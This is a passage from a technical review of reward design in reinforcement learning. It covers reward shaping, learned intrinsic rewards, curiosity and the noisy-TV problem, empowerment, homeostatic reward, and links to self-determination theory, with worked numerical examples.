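Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term γᵀΦ(sₜ) approaches zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). This amount depends on the agent's starting state, not its actions. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), and doesn't change which action is best.

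*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) relates this to potentials in physics and shows how to interpret shaping formally as a gradient. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that no other kind of added reward has this guarantee. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, their proof relied on a strong assumption about the transition probabilities, and Jenner and colleagues later proved a similar result under weaker assumptions.

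The guarantee is useful for an agent that will eventually find the best policy and only needs to find it faster. But it also prevents shaping from helping the forager that kept returning to one corridor. The guarantee holds for any transition probabilities, including the false ones in the agent's model. A planner with unlimited depth would therefore make the same plan with or without the shaping reward, and would stay stuck. The reward for neglected actions works because it changes which plan is best under the model.

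Shaping does affect an agent that plans only d steps ahead. The extra rewards along a plan add up to γᵈΦ(s_d) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ and s_d are the states in which the plan starts and ends. This amounts to scoring the final state of each plan, as chess programs have long done. Sorg shows that a freely chosen reward can do everything such a score can, and does better for some agents. He tested this in several environments, including the board game Othello.

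### Learning the reward during the agent's lifetime

All these rewards came from trying many candidates, each on a fresh simulation. Later in 2010, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, introduced policy gradient for reward design (PGRD), a method that improves the reward during the agent's single lifetime.

A policy-gradient method adjusts the numbers that determine an agent's behaviour in whichever direction increases its return. Sorg and colleagues noticed that in a planning agent the reward weights are numbers of this kind, because the planner turns them into behaviour. If η stands for the reward weights, μ for the resulting action probabilities and U for the objective return, the gradient has two parts:

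(effect of η on U) = (effect of μ on U) × (effect of η on μ)

Standard policy-gradient methods already estimate the effect of μ on U. The effect of η on μ has to pass through the planner. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features φ, such as being fed or taking a neglected action. The effect of the weights on the planned value of action a in situation o, for a planner of depth d, is then:

g_d(o, a) = φ(o, a) + γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) g_{d−1}(o′, b)

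Here T is the agent's model, the sum runs over the possible next situations o′, and b is the best action in o′ according to the planner. The formula has the same form as the planning calculation, with features in place of reward. It gives the amount of each feature the agent would collect by following its plan, so the agent can compute it while planning.

At each step, the agent updates a running record z of how the weights affected its recent choices, then changes the weights:

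z ← βz + ∇μ(a)/μ(a)

η ← η + αrz

The number r is the objective reward. When the agent eats, the update strengthens the weights that made its recent actions more likely. Sorg and colleagues prove that the weights converge, typically near a local optimum, if the model is fixed, the step sizes are suitable and a small extra term keeps the weights bounded. They left the extra term out of the experiments.

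They tested the method on the worm grid with planning depths from 0 to 6. In this version depth 6 is enough, because the planner also counts the reward for the action at the end of the plan. Agents at every lower depth ate more when their rewards could change. With a separate weight for every combination of situation and action, agents at all depths approached the best possible score. With only a few weights, mostly on features like the one for neglected actions, agents of depth 3 to 5 reached that score sooner, but agents of depth 0 to 2 never did.

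In another test, the agents had a fixed model that left out the walls between the corridors. They eventually learned rewards that fully compensated for this error, though learning took more than ten times as long. Deeper planning slowed learning, and the agent that ignored the model learned fastest. Sorg and colleagues also prove that an expressive enough reward can compensate for any error in the model. However, such a reward contains most of what the agent knows about how to act, which makes it an indirect form of policy.

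### The chain rule for an agent that learns

PGRD adjusts the reward of an agent that plans, but in many agents the reward influences behaviour by training a policy, usually a neural network. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) worked out the gradient for such agents. The paper calls the learned reward intrinsic, but the reward serves one task, so "internal" fits it better.

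The agent has two sets of numbers: θ for its policy and η for its internal reward. J_ex is the expected return in extrinsic reward, such as the score in a game. J_ex+in also includes the internal reward, multiplied by a constant λ. First the agent updates its policy using both rewards:

θ′ = θ + α∇_θ J_ex+in(θ)

It then updates the internal reward using the extrinsic return alone:

η′ = η + β∇_η J_ex(θ′)

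The extrinsic return does not depend on η directly. It depends on the new policy θ′, which depends on η through the first update. The chain rule combines the two steps:

∇_η J_ex(θ′) = ∇_θ′ J_ex(θ′) × ∇_η θ′

The first factor is how the extrinsic return responds to a small change in the new policy. The second is how the new policy would have differed if the internal reward had been slightly different. For an action a taken at time t, the second factor is approximately:

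∇_η θ′ ≈ αλ Σ γⁱ⁻ᵗ ∇_η r_in(sᵢ, aᵢ) × ∇_θ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The sum covers the steps i from t onward.

As a small example, suppose an agent chooses once between A and B. Its policy has one parameter, θ, and it chooses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). With θ = 0, the two choices are equally likely. A gives an extrinsic reward of 1 and B gives nothing. The internal reward for A is η, which starts at 0. Let α and λ both be 1.

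The slope of the combined return is p(1 − p)(1 + η) = 0.25, so θ′ = 0.25. Each extra unit of η would have raised θ′ by another 0.25, which is the second factor. At the new policy, the agent chooses A with probability 0.562, so the slope of the extrinsic return is 0.562 × 0.438 = 0.246, which is the first factor. The product is positive, about 0.06, so the agent raises its internal reward for A. If B had brought the extrinsic reward instead, the product would have been −0.06 and the internal reward for A would have fallen.

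Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games by adding it to an agent that was reasonably advanced for 2018. The learned reward improved performance in all 15 games, and by more than 10% in nine. But they tried up to 24 combinations of settings for the new method in each game and plotted the best results, while the original agent kept its default settings, so some of the improvement may come from the tuning.

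Their tests on simulated walking robots are more convincing, because they didn't tune the method separately for each robot. The robots received their extrinsic reward only once every 20 steps. The learned reward helped in four of the five cases and hurt in the fifth. In another version, the policy learned from the learned reward alone, and in three of the five cases it did about as well as with both rewards. The learned reward must therefore have contained most of the information the robot needed about its task.

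These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The method also has a lasting limit, because its gradient accounts for only the next policy update. If exploration would help the agent only after hundreds of updates, the gradient gives the internal reward no credit for encouraging it.

### Rewards that last many lifetimes

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, addressed that limit by evaluating a reward function over an agent's whole lifetime, which can include hundreds of attempts at a task. Each lifetime begins with a random policy and a newly drawn task, and only the reward function carries over to the next. This is the same optimal reward problem posed in 2009, but the search uses gradients instead of being exhaustive.

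The reward function is a recurrent neural network that takes in everything that has happened so far in the agent's lifetime. Calculating the gradient through thousands of policy updates is infeasible, so Zheng and colleagues calculate it through a limited number and use a learned value function to estimate the extrinsic reward still to come in that lifetime.

In one test, the agent had to find an invisible goal in a set of rooms. The goal stayed in the same place for a lifetime of 200 attempts. The network learned to reward the agent for visiting new places until it found the goal, then for going straight back to it. Two standard curiosity rewards, one based on how often the agent had visited a place and the other on prediction error, kept encouraging exploration after the agent had found the goal.

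A second test had three objects, A, B and C. In each lifetime, A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward led agents to avoid B, try A and C, and then keep returning to the better of the two. When A and C swapped values every 250 attempts, the network began to give negative rewards for the current favourite a few attempts before the swap. The agent's behaviour became less fixed, and it adapted quickly.

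These results partly answer the criticism that the experimenters chose the features, such as the time since an action, in the 2009 and 2010 experiments. Here the network learned what to count as new. This required many lifetimes of training on a set of tasks that the experimenters had designed so that exploration was useful.

Zheng and colleagues also asked why this knowledge should be stored in a reward when a policy can hold it too. When nothing changed between training and testing, RL², a method that carries over a policy, did better because its agents already knew how to move around. The learned reward did better when the agent's actions or learning method changed. It still worked after the experimenters swapped left with right and up with down, while the transferred policies did badly. It also worked for agents that could move diagonally and for agents that used Q-learning, which was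 not the learning method used in training. The network rewards outcomes rather than the actions that caused them, so a new agent can find its own way to the same result.

Zheng and colleagues show that a reward learned for one agent is useful to another, but not that it is the best reward for the second agent. Their result need not contradict the claim by Sorg and colleagues that the best reward depends on the agent's limits, though it may seem to. The new agents also had much the same limit as the old ones, since both started out knowing nothing about the task. An agent with a different limit, such as a sensor that gives the same reading in two rooms, might need a different reward.

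### Rewards written by language models

In all these gradient methods, a designer chooses the form of the reward in advance, such as a few weighted features or a neural network, and learning sets the weights. In REvolve and R²E, described in the previous section, a language model writes the whole reward function.

These methods keep the two levels of the 2018 algorithm. An agent learns from the internal reward, and an outer process changes that reward to improve a separate measure of success. The outer process does not need derivatives, meaning calculations of how a small change in the reward would alter the agent's behaviour. It can therefore work with any agent that learns from reward. A person can also read the resulting program to see what it rewards.

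The drawback is that each candidate needs its own training run, whereas the 2018 method adjusts the reward after every policy update. A single score for a whole run also gives much less information than a gradient does about which part of the reward to change. The written comments that REvolve adds to the score may partly make up for this if they identify what went wrong.

It is less clear whether language models write rewards that suit an agent's particular limits. Selection favours such rewards, because they are scored on what the trained agent does. But a language model's first proposals draw on human writing about the task, which would suggest rewarding a forager for finding food. The blind forager did best when the reward for neglected actions was almost seven times as large as the reward for being fed. Nothing in the task description would suggest that number, so the model would need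 to be told how the agent plans, or to work it out from failed runs. A direct test would be to give the same model the same task for two agents with different limits, and compare the rewards it wrote for them.

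## Hand-built internal rewards: curiosity, learning progress, empowerment and bodily need

Other researchers wrote internal rewards by hand instead of searching for them. They usually started from an idea about what animals find worthwhile: surprise, learning, having options or meeting a bodily need. A hand-written formula takes far less computation than a search, but its designer has to foresee everything an agent might do to obtain the reward. Each of these ideas has led to unwanted behavior.

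### Curiosity as prediction error

Schmidhuber's early work on artificial curiosity, in 1991, included a very simple reward. The agent learns a world model M, which predicts the next state, and its reward is the size of the model's mistake. A common version squares the error:

rⁱ = |s′ − M(s, a)|²

The playroom agent of 2004 received its reward only for events on a built-in list. A reward based on prediction error needs no such list, because it can be computed for every transition. This approach has remained popular. *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Latyshev and Panov, 2023) compares 18 methods, nine of which use the error or uncertainty of the agent's model.

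Suppose a switch always turns a screen white, which counts as 1. The model first predicts black, or 0, and moves its prediction halfway to 1 on each visit. A second screen shows black or white at random, and the model has settled on 0.5, the best possible prediction.

| Visit | Squared error, switch | Squared error, random screen | Fall in error, switch | Fall in error, random screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
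| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.25 | 0.047 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.25 | 0.012 | 0 |

From the third visit on, the random screen always brings more reward than the switch. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem appeared quickly once agents with this reward entered random environments.

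Interest revived around 2017, when neural networks could predict what would happen next from a camera image. Predicting every pixel is wasteful, because much of an image has nothing to do with the agent. One remedy is to train a network to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it. The features it learns tend to leave out things the agent can't affect, such as leaves moving in the wind. The curiosity reward is then based only on the error in predicting those features.

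*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a direct test in which the experimenters put a TV in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically, both with the features just described and with features from a random network. In very long runs, the agents sometimes learned to reach the maze's reward consistently. The remedy fails here because the picture now depends on the agent's action but is still unpredictable.

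The problem can arise without true randomness. According to the same study, an orderly environment can be unpredictable to an agent with a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or a restricted view. The dark room in the experiment by Sorg and colleagues was an example, and the best reward there had a large negative weight on prediction error.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known success of this period in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. A fixed network with random weights turns each image into a set of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers instead of the next state. The second network makes larger errors on images unlike those it has trained on, so its error measures novelty. With this reward, an agent scored above the human average on *Montezuma's Revenge* and occasionally finished the first level. The team believed it was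 the first agent to beat that average without demonstrations or access to the game's hidden state.

Success in games is only limited evidence for curiosity as a reward, because people design games so that progress leads to new scenery. The 2018 curiosity study suggests that the score in such environments is often aligned with seeking novelty. Warehouses and kitchens are not designed to have this alignment.

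Random network distillation removes one source of noise, since the fixed network always produces the same output for the same image. But a TV that keeps showing new images still keeps the prediction error high. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) reports that agents with this reward kept watching a noisy TV in a maze, and watched it less when they also had a memory that could reconstruct earlier surprises. Of the curiosity methods in that test, only the one with the memory beat an agent with no curiosity, by 0.9 to 0.85.

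Another approach trains several models on the same experience and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. After enough visits to the random screen, every model predicts about 0.5, so they agree and the reward disappears, even though every prediction is still wrong. The drawback is having to train several models. The method also works only if the models disagree where more experience would help, and models with the same weakness may agree on a wrong prediction.

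### Learning progress

Schmidhuber proposed another remedy in 1991, which was to reward the fall in error instead of the error itself. If e(t) is the model's average error around time t, the reward is:

rⁱ = e(t − n) − e(t)

The last two columns of the table above show this reward with n equal to one visit. The agent gets 0.75 from the switch, then 0.188, then less and less as it learns the switch, and it gets nothing from the random screen. The reward that Barto and Şimşek tried after the playroom, for improvement in the option models, is of the same kind. Latyshev and Panov list modern variants, including one that measures the fall in error over several steps and another that measures how far the model's predictions shift when it learns from a new observation.

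The random screen was a convenient example because its squared error is exactly 0.25 every time. In most noisy places the error varies, which makes it hard to tell progress from luck. If the screen showed the roll of a die, the best prediction would be 3.5, and the squared error would be 0.25, 2.25 or 6.25 depending on the roll. It would average 2.92 and never improve. An agent could estimate its progress by comparing the average error over one block of visits with the average over the next. The true progress is zero, but the estimates have a standard deviation of about 1.1 with ten visits per block and 0.35 with a hundred. A real improvement of 0.1 would be hard to detect even with a thousand visits per block.

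Longer blocks also delay the reward, so the agent may have finished learning somewhere by the time it can be fairly sure it was making progress there. If the designer takes the absolute value of the change to avoid negative rewards, the fluctuations no longer cancel out. With ten visits per block, the die would then earn the agent about 0.9 per comparison, so the agent would again be rewarded for watching noise, as in the noisy-TV problem.

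This reward also gives an agent little reason to persist with anything that starts slowly. If a skill takes a hundred attempts before the error begins to fall, the first ninety-nine earn no reward. The agent also has to decide which experiences to average together, which is easy with two screens but harder for a robot that never sees exactly the same image twice.

Researchers are still working on the estimate. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) proposes a reward for cumulative improvement in prediction error and tests it in a 30 × 30 grid where every cell displays a 200-pixel image. The program redraws the images in one half of the grid at random, so the world model can learn only the other half. The paper compares its reward with both of Schmidhuber's 1991 rewards and two versions of random network distillation, one that receives the agent's coordinates and one that receives the image. Coordinates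 contain no noise, so the random images don't distract an agent that measures novelty by location. A designer can therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing the right input, but must know in advance which parts of the input are noise.

### Empowerment

Both of these rewards depend on what the agent has learned so far. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment, which depends only on the agent's situation. It measures how much the agent's actions could influence what it senses later. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) explains the idea by noting that seemingly unrelated goals, such as money, status, health and stable blood sugar, all leave an organism with more control over its surroundings.

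The definition comes from information theory. The mutual information I(A; S′) between an action A and the next state S′ is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It depends on how often the agent picks each action, and empowerment is the largest value it can take:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a grid with four moves. From an open cell, the moves lead to four different cells, so empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave the agent where it is, so there are three possible results and empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. At the end of a corridor there are two possible results, which gives 1 bit, and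 in a sealed cell the agent can only stay where it is, which gives 0 bits.

A noisy TV that the agent can't affect adds nothing to empowerment, because the picture carries no information about the agent's actions. A button that switches the TV to one of a thousand random channels adds little. If the agent can only choose whether to press it, the agent's influence can't exceed 1 bit.

Looking one step ahead is often not enough to tell a good position from a bad one, so researchers usually consider sequences of n actions and the state at the end of them. In the open grid, the 16 sequences of two moves lead to only nine cells, so empowerment is 3.17 bits. Because the number of sequences grows as 4ⁿ, Salge and colleagues estimate empowerment from a sample of them.

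Computing the maximum is impractical when the states are images. Belikov describes a substitute that uses a network q, trained to guess the action from the states before and after it:

rⁱ = log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)

The agent gets a high reward when its action was hard to predict but easy to identify from its effect. In the open cell, an agent that picks all four moves equally often receives log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼ = 2 bits. In the corner, it receives 2 bits for a move that works and 1 bit for one that doesn't, since the network can't infer from the effect which wall the agent hit. The average is 1.5 bits, below the empowerment of 1.58. On average, this reward can't exceed empowerment, and it equals it only if the network is accurate and the agent chooses its actions in the best proportions.

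Salge and colleagues put an agent with no task in a block world it could alter, similar to the game *Minecraft*. The agent's changes made more places accessible and dealt with threats to its survival. Agents with different bodies built recognisably different worlds. The program contained no reward for building, so this is good evidence that empowerment produces sensible behaviour in a simple world whose rules the agent already knows.

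But empowerment ignores how useful the options are. A state from which the agent could reach ten useless places scores higher than one from which it could reach two valuable ones. Using one option often means giving up others, as when an agent spends money, so an agent that maximises empowerment may never spend any. Belikov notes that an agent may also stay in a small area where it can switch among many states. Salge and colleagues present empowerment as a complement to curiosity, since it still gives an agent something to do when there is nothing new to learn.

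### Bodily need as reward

Hull's idea that reward is the reduction of a bodily deficit is the oldest of the four. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) revived it in mathematical form by combining it with reinforcement learning in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*.

The agent first needs a body, or at least some variables that play the part of one. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*, give a recipe for adding them to an MDP:

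1. Split the state into internal variables, such as temperature or battery charge, and external ones, such as location. Each part has its own transition probabilities.
2. Limit how the two parts affect each other. Cold weather lowers body temperature only through the skin, so the body changes less than the weather does.
3. Make primary reward depend on what happens to the internal variables.

Lee and colleagues trace the idea to W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, who defined survival as keeping certain "essential variables" within bounds. They acknowledge that Singh and colleagues had already divided the state in this way. The 2004 design placed the critic in an internal environment whose contents the designer could choose, and Lee and colleagues fill that environment with variables that determine whether the agent survives.

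Keramati and Gutkin represent the body as a point H, with one coordinate hᵢ for each variable. The ideal body is the set point H*. The drive is a measure of the distance between them:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

With m = n = 2 this is ordinary straight-line distance. If an outcome, such as a meal, changes the body by K, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Keramati and Gutkin recommend n > m > 1. The table shows what a meal that restores one unit of energy is worth with n = 4 and m = 2:

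| State before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units short of energy | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 unit short of energy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| At the set point | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 short of energy and 4 short of water | 18.4 | 16.5 | 1.9 |

The same meal is worth more to a hungrier agent, and less to one that is also very thirsty. When the agent is three units short of energy, a single meal brings a reward of 5 and a double meal brings 8. The agent should therefore prefer a certain single meal to an even chance of a double meal or nothing, which brings an average of 4. Earlier models, which multiplied the value of food by the level of hunger, reproduce the effect of hunger but not the effect of thirst or the dislike of risk.

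### Why reward and stability coincide

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent which maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point, provided that it discounts the future. They work in continuous time, but the result takes one line in discrete steps. Write Dₜ for the drive at step t. The discounted total of all rewards is:

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

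The agent can't change D₀, its drive at the start, so if γ is below 1, it can increase the total only by reducing the last bracket, the discounted sum of its future deviations.

If γ equals 1, the total reward depends only on the first and last values of the drive. Suppose a safe plan takes the drive from 4 to 1 to 0 and keeps it there for a step, while a dangerous one takes it from 4 to 9, back to 4 and then to 0. The rewards are 3, 1 and 0 for the safe plan and −5, 5 and 4 for the dangerous one, so both add up to 4. With γ = 0.9, the totals are 3.9 and 2.74, so the agent prefers the safe plan.

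This reward resembles potential-based shaping with −D as the potential, but shaping multiplies the potential of the new state by γ. With that γ, all the later drives would cancel, and the agent would have no reason to look after its body. The homeostatic reward omits the γ, so keeping the drive low becomes a goal for the agent rather than only a hint about how to reach one.

Keramati and Gutkin think their result explains why animals discount future rewards at all. The argument depends on defining reward as a *change* in drive. A designer could instead give the agent a reward of −D at every step, and an agent with a fixed lifetime would stay near its set point without discounting. So discounting is necessary for stability only if animals' reward tracks changes in drive.

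The result also concerns discounted deviations rather than survival. With γ = 0.9, a deviation fifty steps away counts for about half a percent of an immediate one. Keramati and Gutkin do show that a learning agent can avoid extremes it has never experienced. They started simulated agents 30 units from the set point, with no knowledge and moves of one unit up or down. Each step in the wrong direction brought a small punishment, so long runs of such steps were rare, and none of 100,000 agents went further than 61 units in 1,500 trials. This finding applies to a body that changes gradually and reversibly, but not to dangers like poison, where a single action is fatal.

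### What this recovers from Hull

In Hull's theory, animals respond to a drive they already have, so it had trouble explaining why they sometimes act before they have any deficit. Keramati and Gutkin cite an experiment in which a signal came before each injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature faded. On the ninth day the animals got the signal without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, because a reinforcement learner can act on a predicted drive, and warming up early reduces the total future deviation from normal temperature.

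Secondary reinforcement needs no extra assumption, since it comes with TD learning, as in the opening example of the light and the food.

Food injected into a vein reduces hunger but doesn't reward the animal, which contradicts Hull. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain calculates reward from an estimate of the food's effect, based on its taste and smell, long before digestion. Injected food has no taste, so the estimated effect is zero. Saccharin tastes as if it contained energy, so animals seek it although it contains none. The body responds to what the food actually contains, so an animal can be full without having been rewarded.

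With this answer, stability now depends on accurate estimates. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a constant T to the reward. With the numbers in the table and T = 2, a meal at the set point brings −1 + 2 = 1, so an agent that considers only the next meal eats it. One unit above the set point, another meal brings −3 + 2 = −1, so the agent stops. It has overeaten by one unit, and it will do so again each time it returns to the set point. Homeostatic reward fails in this way whenever the agent can get a cue that normally predicts a benefit, such as taste, without getting the benefit itself.

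The model does not explain exploration, and neither did Hull's. At the set point, every change makes the drive larger, so a warm and well-fed agent has nothing to gain by opening a latch. One could add a variable for stimulation with its own set point, but that would bring back the growing list of drives that White objected to. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) classifies hunger as an internal but extrinsic motivation. By that classification, Keramati and Gutkin's theory is about extrinsic reward.

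Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, use battery level and mission time as the internal variables of simulated vehicles searching for a hidden target. The agent receives a larger penalty as these move away from their normal range, which pushes it toward efficient routes. The penalty is capped so that a nearly empty battery doesn't outweigh everything else the agent is learning. They report faster learning and safer movement than with standard methods, but these results are for the whole architecture, which also includes planning and learned responses to radio signals.

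### Rewards that change as the agent learns

In an MDP, the reward for a given transition always follows the same rule. Curiosity breaks this condition because the reward depends on the agent's own record or model, which the state leaves out. An agent may receive a large reward the first time it enters a room and almost none the tenth time, although its position and action are the same.

Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, explain why this matters. Suppose an agent stands in a hall between two rooms and receives a reward of 1 for its first visit to each. After visiting one room, it should go to the other. A policy that depends only on position can't follow that rule, because the hall looks the same whichever room the agent has visited. The best it can do is choose at random with equal probability, which takes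 two more tries on average to find the second room. The problem has become a partially observable MDP, because the agent can't observe which rooms it has already visited. Most of the learning algorithms used with curiosity have guarantees only for fully observable problems.

The remedy is to put the missing information into the state. If the state records which rooms the agent has visited, the reward is again a fixed function of state and action, and the record changes predictably as the agent moves. Homeostatic reward likewise needs hunger in the state, because the same meal can be worth 5 when the agent is hungry and 1 when it is less so. Empowerment depends only on the current state if the agent knows how its world works, but if the agent has to learn q, its reward changes as q improves.

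Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested the remedy with several exploration rewards. One was β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s and β sets the size of the reward. In a maze that required 75 coordinated actions to reach the goal, three learning algorithms came close to the best possible score only when the state included the visit counts. This was true even of the one algorithm that had a memory and could in principle have learned to count visits itself.

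They also compared it with training one policy to explore and a separate one for the task, as Şimşek and Barto had suggested. The test was DeepSea, a task with rare rewards that gets harder as its size increases. In each cell below, the first score is for separate policies and the second is for visit counts in the state:

| Learning algorithm | Size 20 | Size 24 | Size 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.40 / 0.70 | 0.53 / 0.65 | 0.10 / 0.42 |
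| A2C | 0.42 / 0.11 | 0.07 / 0.08 | 0.09 / 0.04 |
| PPO | −0.01 / 0.13 | 0.63 / 0.07 | −0.01 / 0.09 |

Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that their method does better on the harder versions. This holds for DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, but not for A2C, and the results for PPO are mixed.

The number of possible states also grows quickly. Marks for 20 rooms have over a million combinations, so the method relies on a neural network to generalise across them. For prediction-error curiosity, the state would have to include the world model itself, which may have millions of weights. Şimşek and Barto met this difficulty in 2006, when the ideal state for their exploring agent included its entire value function. Visit counts and similar summaries are small enough to add to the state, but a whole network is usually too large.

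When the reward changes, old rewards for novelty also persist in the agent's value estimates, as *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out. The same thing happened in the playroom. Lowering the weight on curiosity affects only future rewards and leaves the old estimates in place. Extra state variables would only partly solve this problem.

A curiosity reward that never dies out can also change which policy the agent ends up with. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this as a reason to reduce the reward's weight over time. But the reward then also depends on time, which the state leaves out unless the designer adds it.

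### Combining the signals

These rewards fail in different circumstances, so it is natural to combine them. Noise attracts an agent that seeks prediction error but adds little to empowerment. Curiosity would move an empowered agent out of its corner, and hunger would interrupt both. The usual method, according to Aubret and colleagues, is a weighted sum:

r = αr_int + βr_ext

The weights in this sum are hard to justify because the signals have different units. Empowerment is measured in bits, prediction error in squared pixels, and drive in whatever units the designer chose for the body. Prediction error also shrinks as the model learns, and a learned estimate of empowerment changes too, so weights that suit the start of training may not suit the end. The signals may also conflict. Keramati and Gutkin identify their drive with "surprise" in the free-energy theory of the brain, which is how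 improbable a bodily state is for that kind of organism. An agent with both curiosity and a body would then seek surprise in the world while avoiding surprising states of its own body, such as an unusual temperature.

Recent work has shown more often that internal rewards can be combined than that combining them is useful. In the skill-learning method described earlier, Lintunen added two measures of difference between skills. The resulting 16 skills varied both in direction and in how widely the agent moved, so neither measure dominated the other. The experiment used an empty two-dimensional space with no task, so it did not show whether the more varied skills would be useful.

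Yang (2024), in *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning Based Cognitive Modeling*, has the agent learn the weights. Its reward is the sum of several utilities, each multiplied by the current weight of the corresponding need. Yang reports better performance than four standard algorithms in scenarios from the shooting game *Doom*. However, in the version based on Q-learning, the agent chooses the weights together with its action to get the highest expected weighted reward. If one need is well satisfied and another badly neglected, the agent can raise its reward by giving more weight to the satisfied one. An animal, by contrast, can't decide to give its hunger less weight. The reward-learning methods in the previous section prevented this problem by evaluating the weights against a separate objective.

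Belikov reviews how empowerment, curiosity and learning progress can each leave an agent stuck, and argues that the environment has to supply some of the pressure to move on. He proposes a world with limited resources, where an agent that had settled in a small area with many options would eventually run short of energy and have to leave. The proposal includes a plan for experiments but no results yet, so it is unknown whether scarcity would lead such agents to more complex behaviour or only to another place to settle.

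## Comparing internal-reward models with human and animal motivation

The designers of these rewards borrowed the ideas of curiosity, competence and bodily need from psychology, but that doesn't make their agents models of people. Psychology and reinforcement learning also use "intrinsic motivation" differently. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), a retrospective on Edward Deci's early psychology experiments, defines intrinsically motivated behaviour as behaviour someone does out of interest, enjoyment or curiosity. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that reinforcement learning researchers normally use the phrase for any interpretable term added to a reward function. A bonus for looking at red objects would therefore count, even though it isn't interest in the psychological sense.

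### Three psychological needs

Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory, which supplied much of the psychology behind the 2004 agent, holds that people have three basic psychological needs. Competence is the feeling of being effective and of using and extending one's abilities. Autonomy is the feeling that one's actions are one's own, and relatedness is the feeling of connection to other people. *Advancing Self-Determination Theory via computational modelling* (Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2026) cites a large body of evidence that people enjoy activities more, learn more and persist longer when their surroundings meet these needs.

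Competence has the most counterparts among internal rewards, partly because White's work on it inspired both the theory and some of the agents.

The nearest candidates for relatedness are rewards that depend on other agents. Hughes and colleagues studied a game called Clean Up, in which five players collect apples from an orchard. The apples grow faster if the nearby river is clean, but a player can't clean it and collect apples at the same time. Human groups did well when players could identify one another and track each person's contribution, and failed when everyone was anonymous. The team then gave artificial agents a reward for reputation, which penalised an agent mainly for contributing less than the others, and less heavily when the others took advantage of its work. Groups of these agents also cooperated when they could identify one another and failed when they couldn't.

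The design nearly guaranteed that difference, because the reward depends on knowing who contributed what. It is more informative that the human and artificial groups both solved the problem by taking turns, although the game allowed other solutions, such as dividing up the territory. Hughes and colleagues do not claim that reputation is the only motive that fits their results. Reputation also covers only part of relatedness, since a person can have an excellent reputation in a group and feel close to nobody in it.

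Autonomy is the hardest need to translate. A reinforcement learner always follows its own policy, so the standard mathematics cannot represent an agent that acts against its will. Empowerment doesn't help, because a child whose parents make her practise the piano has as much influence over the keys as one who chose to play. Letting an agent pick its own goals comes closer, but it picks them by a rule that a designer wrote, and nothing in that rule corresponds to endorsing or resenting a goal.

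### What "competence" could mean to a machine

Even competence turns out to be several ideas. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, took four meanings from an analysis of the theory's main texts and looked for a reinforcement learning reward to match each one. Some of their examples are:

| Meaning of competence | A reward that might represent it |
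|---|---|
| Effectance: seeing that one's action had an effect, intended or not | The size of the change an action causes, reduced for familiar states |
| Skill use: noticing that one is using a particular ability | How easily a network can tell which skill the agent is using |
| Task performance: doing well at an intended task | How close the agent is to a goal it has set itself |
| Capacity growth: getting better, or gaining new skills | Learning progress |

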